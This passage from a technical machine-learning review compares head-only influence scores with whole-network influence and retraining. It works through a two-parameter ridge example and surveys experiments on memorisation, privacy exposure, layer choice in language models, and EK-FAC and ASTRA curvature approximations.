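| Training epochs | 8 hidden layers, width 16 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 13.1%, 26.3%, 47.0% |
| Width | 1 hidden layer, 100 epochs | 32, 64, 128 | 47.3%, 25.4%, 42.8% |

These percentages are shares of the fall in LDS, so 26.3% doesn't mean that the LDS fell by 0.263. This matters most when comparing training times, because the different versions of the score gave more similar results near convergence, so the 47% at 1,000 epochs is a share of a smaller fall.

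The share rose with depth, though mostly between one and four hidden layers. The width results make that trend look less certain, since networks with a single hidden layer had shares from 9% to 47% depending on their width. Hong and colleagues provide better support for the trend with a direct measurement, finding that the size of the cross-layer blocks relative to the whole Gauss-Newton matrix rose strongly with depth. The layers' responses to a removed point therefore depend more on one another in deeper networks.

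They also review theory showing that, in networks with one hidden layer and random initial weights, the off-diagonal blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes grows. A language model has a class for every token in its vocabulary, so treating its layers separately may be more reasonable than the Digits results suggest. That would justify ignoring $H_{w\varphi}$, but not $H_{\varphi\varphi}$.

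Dropping the cross-layer blocks is a much milder step than computing the score on the head alone. With two blocks, the simplified score is

$$\tfrac1n\, g_{w,\text{test}}^{\top}H_{ww}^{-1}g_{w,i} + \tfrac1n\, g_{\varphi,\text{test}}^{\top}H_{\varphi\varphi}^{-1}g_{\varphi,i}.$$

The block-diagonal score includes the featurizer's gradients and curvature, and ignores only how the head and the featurizer respond to each other. The head-only score drops the featurizer's contribution entirely. In a network with eight hidden layers, the block-diagonal score adds up contributions from nine layers, and the head-only score keeps only the head's. Hong and colleagues didn't test a head-only score, so their figures show the effect of estimating the featurizer's response less accurately, not of leaving it out.

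## A worked example with two parameters

A model with one featurizer parameter and one head parameter is enough to show that a head-only score can differ from the effect of retraining without a training point, and you can check every number with a pocket calculator.

### The model and its five training points

The inputs are points $x$ in the plane, and the model is

$$f(x) = c\,(u\cdot x), \qquad u = (\cos a, \sin a).$$

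The featurizer is the direction $u$, which depends on a single angle $a$. It turns each input into one feature, $v = u\cdot x$, and the head multiplies that feature by $c$. *Weight Normalization* (2016) proposes a similar split of weight vectors into length and direction to speed up the training of deep networks.

Four of the training points are identical, with $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$. The fifth, the rare point, has $x=(0,1)$ and $y=1$. Joint training minimises

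$$\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(y_j - c\,u\cdot x_j\big)^2 + \tfrac12 c^2.$$

This objective is a sum, not an average, so the factor $\frac1n$ in the earlier formulas drops out. The penalty $\frac12c^2$ is not part of any training point's loss, so it stays the same when we remove a point. The loss on a test point is half its squared error.

Now write $\beta = cu$. Because $u$ has length 1, $c^2$ equals the squared length of $\beta$, so the objective is ordinary ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) on $\beta$. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the closed-form solution, which here is

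$$\beta = (X^{\top}X + I)^{-1}X^{\top}y = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}4\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

So $c = \sqrt{0.89}\approx 0.943$ and $u\approx(0.848, 0.530)$, which is at an angle of about 32 degrees. The model predicts 0.8 for the common points and 0.5 for the rare one. Flipping the signs of both $c$ and $u$ gives the only other minimum, which has the same $\beta$. Retraining therefore leads to the same predictions from any seed, with either a warm or a cold start.

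### Removing the rare point in four ways

Joint retraining without the rare point gives $\beta = (0.8, 0)$, because the remaining data contain no information about the second coordinate and the penalty pulls it to zero. On a test point identical to the rare one, the loss rises from $\frac12(0.5)^2 = 0.125$ to $\frac12(1)^2 = 0.5$, a change of 0.375. On a test point at $(1,0)$ with label 1, the loss does not change.

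The exact leave-one-out formula for a linear head gives the same answer. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves that the formula holds for ridge regression with $X^{\top}X + I$ in place of $X^{\top}X$. The rare point's leverage and residual are then both 0.5, so the coefficients change by $(0,-0.5)$.

In terms of $\beta$, the whole-network Hessian is diagonal with entries 5 and 2. The rare point's gradient is $(0,-0.5)$, and the common test point's is $(-0.2, 0)$. The whole-network influence score is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ for the rare test point. It is 0 for the common test point because the two gradients are nonzero in different coordinates.

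The change of coordinates from the model's actual parameters, $c$ and $a$, to $\beta$ is nonlinear. The score is still the same, because the Hessian at a minimum transforms as it would under a linear change, as *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) explains.

**Head-only score.** With $u$ frozen, the common points have the feature 0.848 and the rare point has 0.530. The head's curvature is

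$$H_{cc} = 4(0.848)^2 + (0.530)^2 + 1 \approx 4.157.$$

The head's gradient is $-0.5\times0.530 = -0.265$ at the rare point and $-0.2\times0.848 = -0.170$ at the common test point. The scores are $0.265^2/4.157 = 0.0169$ for the rare point and $0.170\times0.265/4.157 = 0.0108$ for the common test point.

**Exact head-only retraining.** Refitting $c$ to the four common points, with $u$ still frozen, gives

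$$c = \frac{4(0.848)}{4(0.848)^2+1} \approx 0.875.$$

The prediction for the rare test point falls from 0.5 to 0.464, which raises its loss by 0.0188. The prediction for the common one falls from 0.8 to 0.742, which raises its loss by 0.0133.

| Calculation | Featurizer | Change in loss | Rare test point | Common test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only score | frozen | linear estimate | 0.0169 | 0.0108 |
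| Head-only retraining | frozen | exact | 0.0188 | 0.0133 |
| Whole-network influence | free | linear estimate | 0.125 | 0 |
| Joint retraining | free | exact | 0.375 | 0 |

### Checking the featurizer term

The difference between the two linear estimates should equal the featurizer term from the general formula. With the angle in radians, the blocks of the Hessian are $H_{cc} = 4.157$, $H_{ca} = -1.272$ and $H_{aa} = 2.53$. The featurizer's curvature after the head has adjusted is then

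$$S = 2.53 - \frac{1.272^2}{4.157} \approx 2.141.$$

The gradient with respect to the angle is −0.4 at the rare point and 0.1 at the common test point. After the adjustment for the head, these become −0.481 and 0.0481. The featurizer terms are

$$\frac{(-0.481)^2}{2.141} = 0.1081, \qquad \frac{0.0481\times(-0.481)}{2.141} = -0.0108.$$

For the rare test point, $0.0169 + 0.1081 = 0.125$. For the common test point, the featurizer term cancels the head-only score exactly.

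This cancellation occurs because joint retraining changes both parameters. The head drops from 0.943 to 0.8, further than the 0.875 of head-only retraining, but the direction also rotates to align with the common points, which raises their feature from 0.848 to 1. The product of the head and this feature is therefore 0.8 both before and after retraining.

The example also tests the condition Kounavis and colleagues give for trusting a head-only score, which is that the head's directions are the flattest. With the angle in radians, the head is steeper than the featurizer, so the model doesn't meet this condition. If we measure the angle in full turns instead, the featurizer's curvature becomes about 100. The Hessian then has eigenvalues of about 3.5 and 100.5, and the flatter eigenvector lies within five degrees of the head's axis. The condition now seems well met, but the head-only score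 for the rare test point is still less than a seventh of the whole-network score. The featurizer's gradients grew along with its curvature, so the featurizer term didn't shrink.

### Two separate errors

The head-only score for the rare test point is 0.0169, which is 22 times smaller than the true effect of 0.375. Computing the head-only effect exactly raises the estimate only to 0.0188, because this removes the linearisation error but still leaves the featurizer frozen.

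Whole-network influence lets the featurizer move, but it has the opposite problem of being too small by a factor of three. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) helps explain why. To first order, deleting a training point has the same effect as changing its label to the model's current prediction. Changing the rare point's label from 1 to 0.5 and refitting brings the second coefficient to 0.25, exactly the value that the influence function predicts, whereas deleting the point brings it to 0.

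The rare point's leverage is 0.5, so correcting the parameter change for leverage, as *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) does, doubles the estimate to 0.25. The remaining error of 0.125 comes from approximating the test loss as linear.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes this leverage correction as a replacement for the usual parameter estimate that takes little compute, and tests it on classifiers fitted to frozen embeddings. For the head in our example, the correction gives exactly the refitted value, 0.875. That value still comes from retraining only the head, so the change in loss is still 0.0188.

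More data reduces the linearisation error but not the error from freezing. Suppose there are 40 common points and 10 rare ones, with the same penalty, and we remove one of the rare points. The results for the rare test point are:

- joint retraining: 0.00087
- whole-network influence: 0.00075
- exact head-only retraining: 0.00015
- head-only score: 0.00014

Whole-network influence is now only 13% too low, while the head-only score is about a sixth of the correct value. As you add more data in the same proportions, the ratio of whole-network influence to the true effect approaches 1, and the ratio of the head-only score to the true effect approaches 1/5.

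### What one number can adjust

The head-only score is too small at the rare test point and too large at the common one because, with the direction $u$ frozen, refitting can only multiply every prediction by the same factor, here 0.928. It could not reduce the rare prediction to 0 without also reducing the common prediction to 0. The rare training point influenced $u$, and head-only retraining does not remove that influence.

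Common training points also get nonzero head-only scores for the prediction at the rare test point. Removing one common point changes only the first coefficient, from 0.8 to 0.75, so its true effect on that prediction is zero, but its head-only score is 0.0108. The four common points together score 0.043, more than twice the score of the rare training point, which is solely responsible for the prediction. The rare point still ranks first, so someone who wanted only the top result would get the right answer.

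A wider head can avoid the problem. If the featurizer passes on both coordinates of $x$, perhaps after a rotation, and the head has a separate weight for each, retraining the head alone solves the whole ridge regression. With the same penalty on the head's weights, head-only retraining gives 0.375 and 0. The problem arises when the frozen features don't allow the change that removing the point would cause.

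### Fixing the direction in advance

Now suppose that $u = (0.848, 0.530)$ came from a backbone pretrained on other data, and that our five points trained only $c$. Minimising the same loss over $c$ gives 0.943 again, so this model has the same parameters and makes the same predictions as the jointly trained one.

Removing the rare point no longer changes $u$, because the rare point wasn't used to fit it. The true leave-one-out effects are therefore the same as those from exact head-only retraining, 0.0188 and 0.0133. The head-only scores, 0.0169 and 0.0108, are too low by 10% and 19%, entirely because of linearisation error. Whole-network influence is now the wrong calculation, since it includes a change in $u$ that wouldn't happen.

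So the same finished model can have a leave-one-out effect of 0.375 or 0.0188, depending on how $u$ was trained. To tell which is right, you need to know what data the featurizer was trained on, as well as the parameters and the five training points.

### Limits of the example

Some of these results depend on the numbers, which I chose to make the arithmetic easy. The exact zero for the common test point requires the two kinds of input to be perpendicular and the penalty to have this particular form. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) covers the case where $u$ can have any length and ordinary weight decay applies to both layers. For a model with one output, the combined penalty is then equivalent to the length of $\beta$ rather than its square. With a penalty of $\frac12(c^2+\lVert u\rVert^2)$, removing the rare point would raise the common test loss by about 0.008.

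The normalisation of the penalty matters too. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes a fixed penalty from one that scales with the number of training points. If our penalty scaled this way, removing a point would weaken it by a fifth, and the common test loss would fall by about 0.006.

We can't use the factor of 22 to estimate the error in a large network. In our example, the rare point is a fifth of the data and the only source of information about its direction. A real head may have hundreds of features, which could let it reproduce much more of the joint response, but the featurizer below it also has millions of parameters that can change. The example proves that the head-only score can be far too small and that it can be nonzero when the true effect is zero, but it doesn't establish how often either happens.

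This example also leaves out most of what makes retraining a network unpredictable. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies a somewhat larger toy model, a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and at that stage the training example "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without individual examples showed a similar pattern over time. Our calculation covers only the end of training, so it would miss such a reversal, which matters for networks whose training stops before they converge.

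Our retraining also has no noise to average out, so one run without the rare point settles the question.

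## Experiments that compare head-only scores with retraining

Measuring how removing a training point affects a real network requires many training runs with and without that point. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models to measure such effects, both by retraining the whole network and by refitting only the head. Neither method uses a first-order formula, so linearisation, damping and solver error can't affect the comparison.

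### 4,000 networks and 4,000 heads

Feldman and Zhang's *memorisation* score is self-influence measured with accuracy instead of loss. If a network classifies an image correctly 99% of the time when the image is in its training set and 30% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.69.

Instead of removing images one at a time, they trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the training set. Each image is in the training data of about 2,800 models and absent from the other 1,200, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score. The same models give estimates for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. They also give the influence of each training image on each test image, which is the same difference measured on the test image. The standard error of an estimate is at most about 0.017.

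For whole-network retraining, they trained 4,000 ResNet50s from scratch. For head-only retraining, they used the shortcut from the background section. They took one ResNet50 trained on all 50,000 images and fitted 4,000 new linear heads to its features, each on 70% of the feature vectors. The two methods gave very different results.

| | Whole network retrained | Only the head refitted |
|---|---|---|
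| Training images with memorisation above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |
| Average test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Training–test pairs with influence above 0.15 | 1,015 | 457 |

By whole-network retraining, 36% of the training images pass the memorisation threshold. By head-only retraining, fewer than one in a thousand do.

The test accuracies help to explain why. The ResNet50 that supplied the features was trained on all the images and scored 75.9%. Retraining only the head without 30% of the images lowered accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points, while retraining the whole network without them lowered it by 3.6 points. When only the head was retrained, the features still held nearly all the benefit of the omitted images.

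Feldman and Zhang conclude that the trained featurizer gives a memorised image a feature vector close to those of other images in its class. For example, joint training adjusts the featurizer until a very odd-looking bee has features similar to those of ordinary bees. A new head trained on the ordinary bees but not the odd one then classifies the odd one correctly too. The head's accuracy on that image is about the same whether or not the image is in its training set, so the memorisation score is close to zero.

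More than 38 images may affect the head. Accuracy changes only when the top-ranked class changes, so leaving an image out could raise the head's loss on that image considerably without changing the score. The heads also all use the same network's features, whereas the 4,000 ResNet50s have different features. But neither point seems likely to explain a gap of nearly 500 to 1.

Feldman and Zhang also tested whether the whole-network scores identify training images that affect test accuracy. They deleted all the training images in the 1,015 high-influence pairs and retrained, averaging over 100 runs. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Because they deleted the images as a group, the result doesn't verify any individual score, but the loss was concentrated in the test images that the scores predicted would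 be affected.

The 457 pairs from the refitted heads are harder to interpret. In most of the whole-network pairs, the training and test images look alike, and those with influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. In most of the head-only pairs, Feldman and Zhang saw no resemblance, although a significant fraction did look similar. (The two counts aren't strictly comparable. The 1,015 pairs also had to pass the memorisation threshold, which the 457 can hardly have done with only 38 training images above it.)

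The odd pairs are probably real effects of refitting the head rather than sampling noise, since 0.15 is more than eight times the largest possible standard error. A test image's features, which are the same for all 4,000 heads, might lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a slight shift in the head changes the predicted class. Retraining the whole network would change those features too, so the same training image might no longer determine the prediction.

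### Later evidence on where memorisation occurs

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recomputes the memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 with a different network, WideResNet-16-4. It describes the scores as bimodal, with one cluster of images that the network needs to train on and another that it doesn't. It repeats only the part of Feldman and Zhang's experiment that retrains the whole network, and doesn't refit heads for comparison.

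*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) uses a more similar test. It starts from a network trained on data with some wrong labels, resets one layer to its initial weights, and retrains that layer on only the correctly labelled examples, with the other layers frozen. If the network still reproduces the wrong labels, the information must be in the other layers, because the reset layer was retrained without those examples. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because retraining may have found a different minimum. Feldman and Zhang's result was informative because their heads correctly classified images they had not been trained on, so the layers below must have held the information.

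The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) argues that memorisation probably happens in the last layer or last few layers, because later layers are more specialised. It also describes an experiment that applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to the features at each layer and found that label noise affected only the very last layers. This needn't contradict Feldman and Zhang. Their head is the final linear layer, so anything memorised one layer earlier is already in the featurizer. If memorisation is concentrated near the top of a network, a slightly larger head might capture much more of it.

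Where memorisation occurs may also depend on the kind of training. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) studied image networks that learn features without labels. In a ResNet9, the largest increase in memorisation was at the sixth layer, even though the seventh and eighth each have twice as many parameters.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a high memorisation score proves the featurizer must have seen the image. It trained a ResNet18 on groups of CIFAR-100 classes in sequence, then fitted linear classifiers to the fifth group using features from different stages of training. Even with features learned from other groups, the classifiers got many of the fifth group's images right, including some with the highest memorisation scores. The classifiers had trained on data from the fifth group, so they may have memorised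 some of the images themselves, as you would expect when the backbone is frozen and only the head can adapt to an unusual example.

### A task where head-only scores do well

The best evidence for head-only scores comes from Dorseuil and colleagues, who used them to find the training points most exposed to a privacy attack. They measured exposure by how reliably someone could tell, from a model's loss on a point, whether the model had been trained on it. For each dataset, they trained 200 reference models on random halves of the data and compared the models trained with a given point to those trained without it.

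They then trained 16 more models and used each one separately to compute head-only self-influence for every training point. They did this with both the ordinary influence estimate and the Newton-step version, which corrects for leverage. The table shows the percentage of the 1% most exposed points that were among the 5% with the highest scores. A random ranking would find 5% of them.

| Dataset and model | Featurizer | Training loss | Influence estimate | Newton step |
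|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | trained jointly | 53.7 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | trained jointly | 23.5 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| California Housing, MLP | trained jointly | 52.2 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| SST-2 film reviews, small BERT | trained jointly | 28.2 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| BloodMNIST cell images, DINOv2 | frozen | 74.3 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| SST-2 film reviews, larger BERT | frozen | 10.7 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
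| California Housing, ridge regression | none | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.3 |

In three of the four jointly trained models, the head-only scores clearly beat the training loss, a simple baseline. (They also did better in an eighth setting, UCI Energy, but its top 1% is only about seven points and the results varied greatly between models.) So a score that ignores the featurizer can still find points that matter in a jointly trained network.

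High recall doesn't show that ignoring the featurizer is harmless, though. In the last three rows there is no featurizer to retrain, so the head-only score estimates the full leave-one-out effect. Those rows include both the best and the worst results in the table, so recall evidently depends heavily on factors other than whether the score accounts for the featurizer. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the frozen BERT did badly because it learned very little during training, which left few vulnerable points to find.

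The head-only scores also lost their advantage with a larger model and dataset, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet). They found 18–19% of the most exposed points, compared with 22% for the training loss. Some of these models fitted up to 99% of their training data. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that leverage adds little information when models fit the training data this closely, since its rank correlation with the loss was 0.91, compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100. They also used an approximate Hessian (K-FAC) for this model, which may have made the scores worse.

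For two of the models, they also computed whole-network influence. This took 2.2 hours per model on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 seconds for the head-only scores, and 20 minutes on California Housing, compared with 10 seconds. The table below shows how many of the 1% most exposed points were also in the top 1% by score, which is a stricter test than the one above. It also gives the rank correlation over all training points.

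| | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 | Recall, California Housing | Rank correlation, California Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 17.3% | 0.813 | 22.6% | 0.276 |
| Head-only influence | 24.5% | 0.814 | 46.5% | 0.297 |
| Whole-network influence | 14.9% | 0.821 | 24.6% | 0.266 |

On CIFAR-10, whole-network influence had the highest rank correlation but the lowest recall. It ordered the whole training set about as well as the other methods did, but was worse at finding the extreme points. Dorseuil and colleagues give the rank correlations little weight because most points have an exposure close to chance, so their order is largely noise.

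This wasn't a fair test of whole-network influence in general, because the solver converged only with a damping value of 10, which Dorseuil and colleagues call notably high and say alters the estimates. Heavy damping pushes self-influence towards the squared length of the gradient, and ranking by gradient length found only 8% of the most exposed CIFAR-10 points on the stricter test. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that restricting the score to the last layer may act as a useful regulariser, and cite the fragility Basu and colleagues found in whole-network scores. They also list as a limitation that the restriction "overlooks earlier feature learning".

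### Ranking points and measuring effects

Finding the most exposed points only requires ranking them, so dividing every score by 20 would leave recall unchanged. Estimating a leave-one-out effect also requires the right magnitude, so the same division would make every estimate wrong. Head-only self-influence can't exceed the whole-network value computed with the same damping, but scores that are much too small for every point can still rank the points usefully.

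Dorseuil and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Feldman and Zhang, who counted the images above a fixed threshold. A point with a wrong label or unusual features tends to be hard for both the head and the rest of the network, so the same points will often stand out under both kinds of score. Much of the ranking comes from difficulty alone, since over half of the most exposed CIFAR-10 points can be found using only the training loss.

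The exposure measure isn't an effect size either. Suppose that leaving out one point raises its average loss from 0.10 to 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between models, and leaving out a second point raises its average loss from 1 to 2, with a standard deviation of 1. It's much easier to tell whether a model was trained on the first point, because the change in its loss is five times the standard deviation, while the change for the second point is only equal to it. A score that ranks points perfectly by exposure could therefore rank them poorly by leave-one-out effect.

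A biased score can also rank points better than an unbiased one if it is less noisy. Suppose the true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. An unbiased score adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, so its correlation with the true effects is 0.78. A shrunken score equals a twentieth of the true effect plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its correlation is higher, at 0.86, but its typical error is 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the unbiased score. Averaging each score over 16 models with independent noise reduces the unbiased score's typical error to 0.2 but leaves the shrunken score's at 0.95.

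*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this distinction. It analyses TRAK, an attribution method that simplifies the influence calculation partly by projecting gradients into fewer dimensions. It finds that TRAK's estimates can have substantial absolute error and still reliably separate points with large influence from points with negligible influence.

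Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, compared two scores with Shapley values on a 125-million-parameter language model. A Shapley value averages an example's contribution over many orders of adding the examples. The all-layer score used gradient signals from every layer. The simpler score used features from every layer but only the output layer's gradient signal. Across 100 checkpoints, the simpler score's correlation with the Shapley value averaged 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The all-layer score's correlation averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and fell to about −0.2 at one point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise that accumulates as gradients pass back through the layers. The simpler score isn't a true head-only score, because it uses features from the lower layers, and the Shapley values don't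 measure leave-one-out retraining.

Measuring effect sizes takes far more computation than checking a ranking of extreme points. In a leave-one-out test by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the correlation between the predictions and the outputs of individual retrained models was close to zero. The correlation between average predicted and average measured outputs approached 0.9 only when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

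Dorseuil and colleagues also rank training points only by each point's effect on itself. Ranking them by their effect on a particular test point is harder, because the featurizer term can then be positive or negative and can reverse the order. Experiments on language models test this second kind of ranking.

### The dispute over layers in language models

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue that the last layer is a bad place to compute influence and that the word embeddings, at the bottom of the network, are better. Yeh was also first author of the 2018 paper on representer points, which use only the last layer. Hammoudeh and Lowd quote the 2022 paper's statement that the final layer's features can be "too reductive", and add as evidence their own earlier finding that some attacks on a training set are visible only in a network's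 first layer, while others on the same architecture and dataset are clearly visible in the last.

Most of Yeh and colleagues' scores are versions of TracIn. TracIn takes the dot product of the training and test gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each product by the learning rate, and sums the results. It needs no Hessian, so it can use the gradients of any layer.

The proposed explanation is a "cancellation effect", in which many training examples push the same last-layer weights in opposite directions. Each example can get a large score even though the pushes mostly cancel and the weights hardly move. In a small convolutional text classifier, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first, so the last layer distinguished less between examples.

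For each test example, the experiment deleted the training examples that a score ranked as most helpful to it, retrained the model 10 times, and measured the change in the model's output for the correct class. It then did the same for the examples ranked as most harmful. The table gives the average change over deletions of 10 to 100 examples, first for helpful examples and then for harmful ones. A good score should give a large negative number followed by a large positive one. The influence function on the last layer is the head-only score defined earlier.

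| Dataset and model | Influence function, last layer | TracIn, last layer | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.008 / 0.014 | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.100 / 0.149 |
| AG News, BERT | −0.018 / 0.033 | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.166 / 0.130 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | −0.011 / 0.023 | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.030 / 0.033 |

For the two BERT models, deleting the examples chosen by the word-embedding score had roughly 4 to 12 times the effect of deleting those chosen by the head-only score. The gap was smaller for RoBERTa. A score that replaced the similarity of last-layer features with word overlap also beat the head-only score on both BERT datasets, with −0.067 and 0.063 on toxic comments. It failed on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, and where a single "not" can reverse the answer. A word-embedding score restricted to each example's ten most important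 words did well on MNLI, with −0.198 and 0.169, compared with 0.006 and 0.026 for last-layer TracIn.

These comparisons change more than the set of layers, since the head-only influence function uses a Hessian and TracIn doesn't. The small text classifier gives a cleaner comparison because all its scores were TracIn scores. With the last layer alone, the results were −0.016 and −0.032, so deleting the supposedly harmful examples made the predictions worse. With all the layers, the results were −0.065 and 0.046, and with only the first layer, the word embeddings, they were about the same (−0.077 and 0.045). Adding the featurizer's gradients made a large difference, but there was little evidence that scores from the word embeddings alone were better than scores from the whole network.

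Some of the word embeddings' advantage comes from shared vocabulary, because a word's embedding contributes to the score only if the word occurs in both the training text and the test text. When Yeh and colleagues considered only training texts that shared few words with the test text, deleting examples chosen by any method had no effect on the prediction. Deletion had an effect only when they froze the embeddings during training. The word-embedding score still did better than the head-only score in that test, at −0.018 and 0.026 against −0.009 and 0.008.

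They limit their conclusion about the last layer to classifiers trained end to end, and note that it may not hold if people fine-tune only the last layer. In that case, a head-only score does estimate the full effect of removing a fine-tuning example.

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute both the explanation and the choice of layer. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models, ranging from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. They scored the training examples with one group of layers at a time, deleted the 30% with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured test accuracy. They repeated each setting with 10 seeds.

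The amount of cancellation in a layer correlated only weakly with how well its scores worked (between −0.3 and 0.3). In the larger models, the best scores usually came from the early and middle attention layers, not from the word embeddings. But with the usual averaging of scores over the validation examples, the classification head was still generally the worst choice. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10–15% higher accuracy than the worst. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Vitel and Chhabra (2026) report that in pairwise comparisons between groups of layers on this model, the head won 20% of the time with TracIn and 9% with cosine similarity, compared with about 60% for the best groups.

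The two papers agree that the head does badly when its scores are averaged, but they disagree about which of the other layers to use. Vitel and Chhabra also found that the head's poor results depended on the averaging. In an alternative method, each validation example that the model gets right votes for the training examples with the lowest scores, so a few very large scores can't dominate the result. With voting, last-layer TracIn rose from 12th place to joint first on Mistral 7B, and from 10th to 2nd on RoBERTa-Large. The gradients were the same, so averaging must have obscured useful information they contained about the wrong labels.

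Vitel and Chhabra also test the scores on a ranking task, and even on that task the scores didn't always help. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layers did better than deleting 30% of the examples at random. Vitel and Chhabra look for examples that harm the model overall, while Yeh and colleagues look for examples that affect one prediction. Scores from the head could be good at finding wrong labels and still be bad at explaining individual predictions.

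Neither paper measured leave-one-out effects. Yeh and colleagues deleted at least 10 examples at a time. They say they preferred this because removing one example is more meaningful for convex models, and because people often need to change several examples to fix a prediction. Vitel and Chhabra deleted nearly a third of the data. Both papers retrained the models, so their results are good evidence about which examples to delete in bulk, but they can't show whether a head-only score predicts the effect of deleting one.

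The GPT2-small experiment by Li and colleagues is suitable for comparing head-only scores with retraining. They picked the 50 deleted examples at random before computing any scores, and for each of 487 test queries they calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. Someone could add a head-only score to this comparison without training more models, but would first have to decide what counts as the head, because GPT-2 uses the same weights for its output layer and its word embeddings.

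## Methods that let the featurizer respond, and what they cost

A head-only score needs one forward pass per training example, because the head's gradient can be computed from the features and the prediction. A score that includes the featurizer also needs a backward pass through the lower layers and an estimate of how much those layers would change if the example were removed. Some methods make that estimate separately for each layer. The most complete ones track the featurizer's changes over the whole training run.

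### Curvature one layer at a time

EK-FAC is the method behind the layer-by-layer scores that Grosse and colleagues computed for language models. Because it drops the links between layers, each layer $l$ adds its own term:

$$\sum_{l} \tfrac1n\, g_{l,\text{test}}^{\top}\,(G_l + \lambda I)^{-1} g_{l,i},$$

where $G_l$ is the layer's own block of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The head contributes one term and the featurizer all the others. Anyone who computes the score for every layer can therefore compare the head's term with the total at no extra cost.

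Even one block is too big to invert directly. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its block has 5.6 trillion entries. The layer's gradient for one example is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. EK-FAC averages $aa^{\top}$ and $ss^{\top}$ separately over the data and approximates the block from the two averages, as if $a$ and $s$ were independent. Together, the averages have only 10 million entries. EK-FAC then keeps the eigenvectors of this approximate block and re-estimates its eigenvalues from the data.

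*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main limitations of EK-FAC. The computation for the initial fit grows with the cube of each layer's width, and scoring needs the gradient of every training example. EK-FAC also handles only linear and convolutional layers. Grosse and colleagues reduce the computation needed for scoring by processing dozens of queries in one pass over the data.

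Like other damped influence scores, EK-FAC estimates the PBRF, a small adjustment around the trained parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal representation. It can capture a slight shift in the featurizer, but not the different featurizer that training without the example might have produced.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, use EK-FAC to build a more accurate solver, ASTRA. ASTRA iteratively solves $(G+\lambda I)x = g_{\text{test}}$ for $x$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the whole network. It starts from the EK-FAC solution. At each step, it measures the remaining error on a random batch, multiplies that error by the EK-FAC inverse, and corrects $x$ by a small multiple of the result. EK-FAC drops the blocks of $G$ that link different layers,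 and the repeated corrections restore their effect.

ASTRA has to run its iterations again for each test point, but it usually converged in fewer than 200, whereas the standard iterative solver can take thousands. Stopping the standard solver after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, which mostly suppresses movement in flat directions. Wang and colleagues found that these directions matter, since the LDS fell when they kept only the steep ones.

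The scores were tested against models retrained on random halves of the data, averaged over seeds. ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when its scores were averaged over several trained models. For a convolutional network, ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10, averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so this improvement can't all come from restoring the links between layers.

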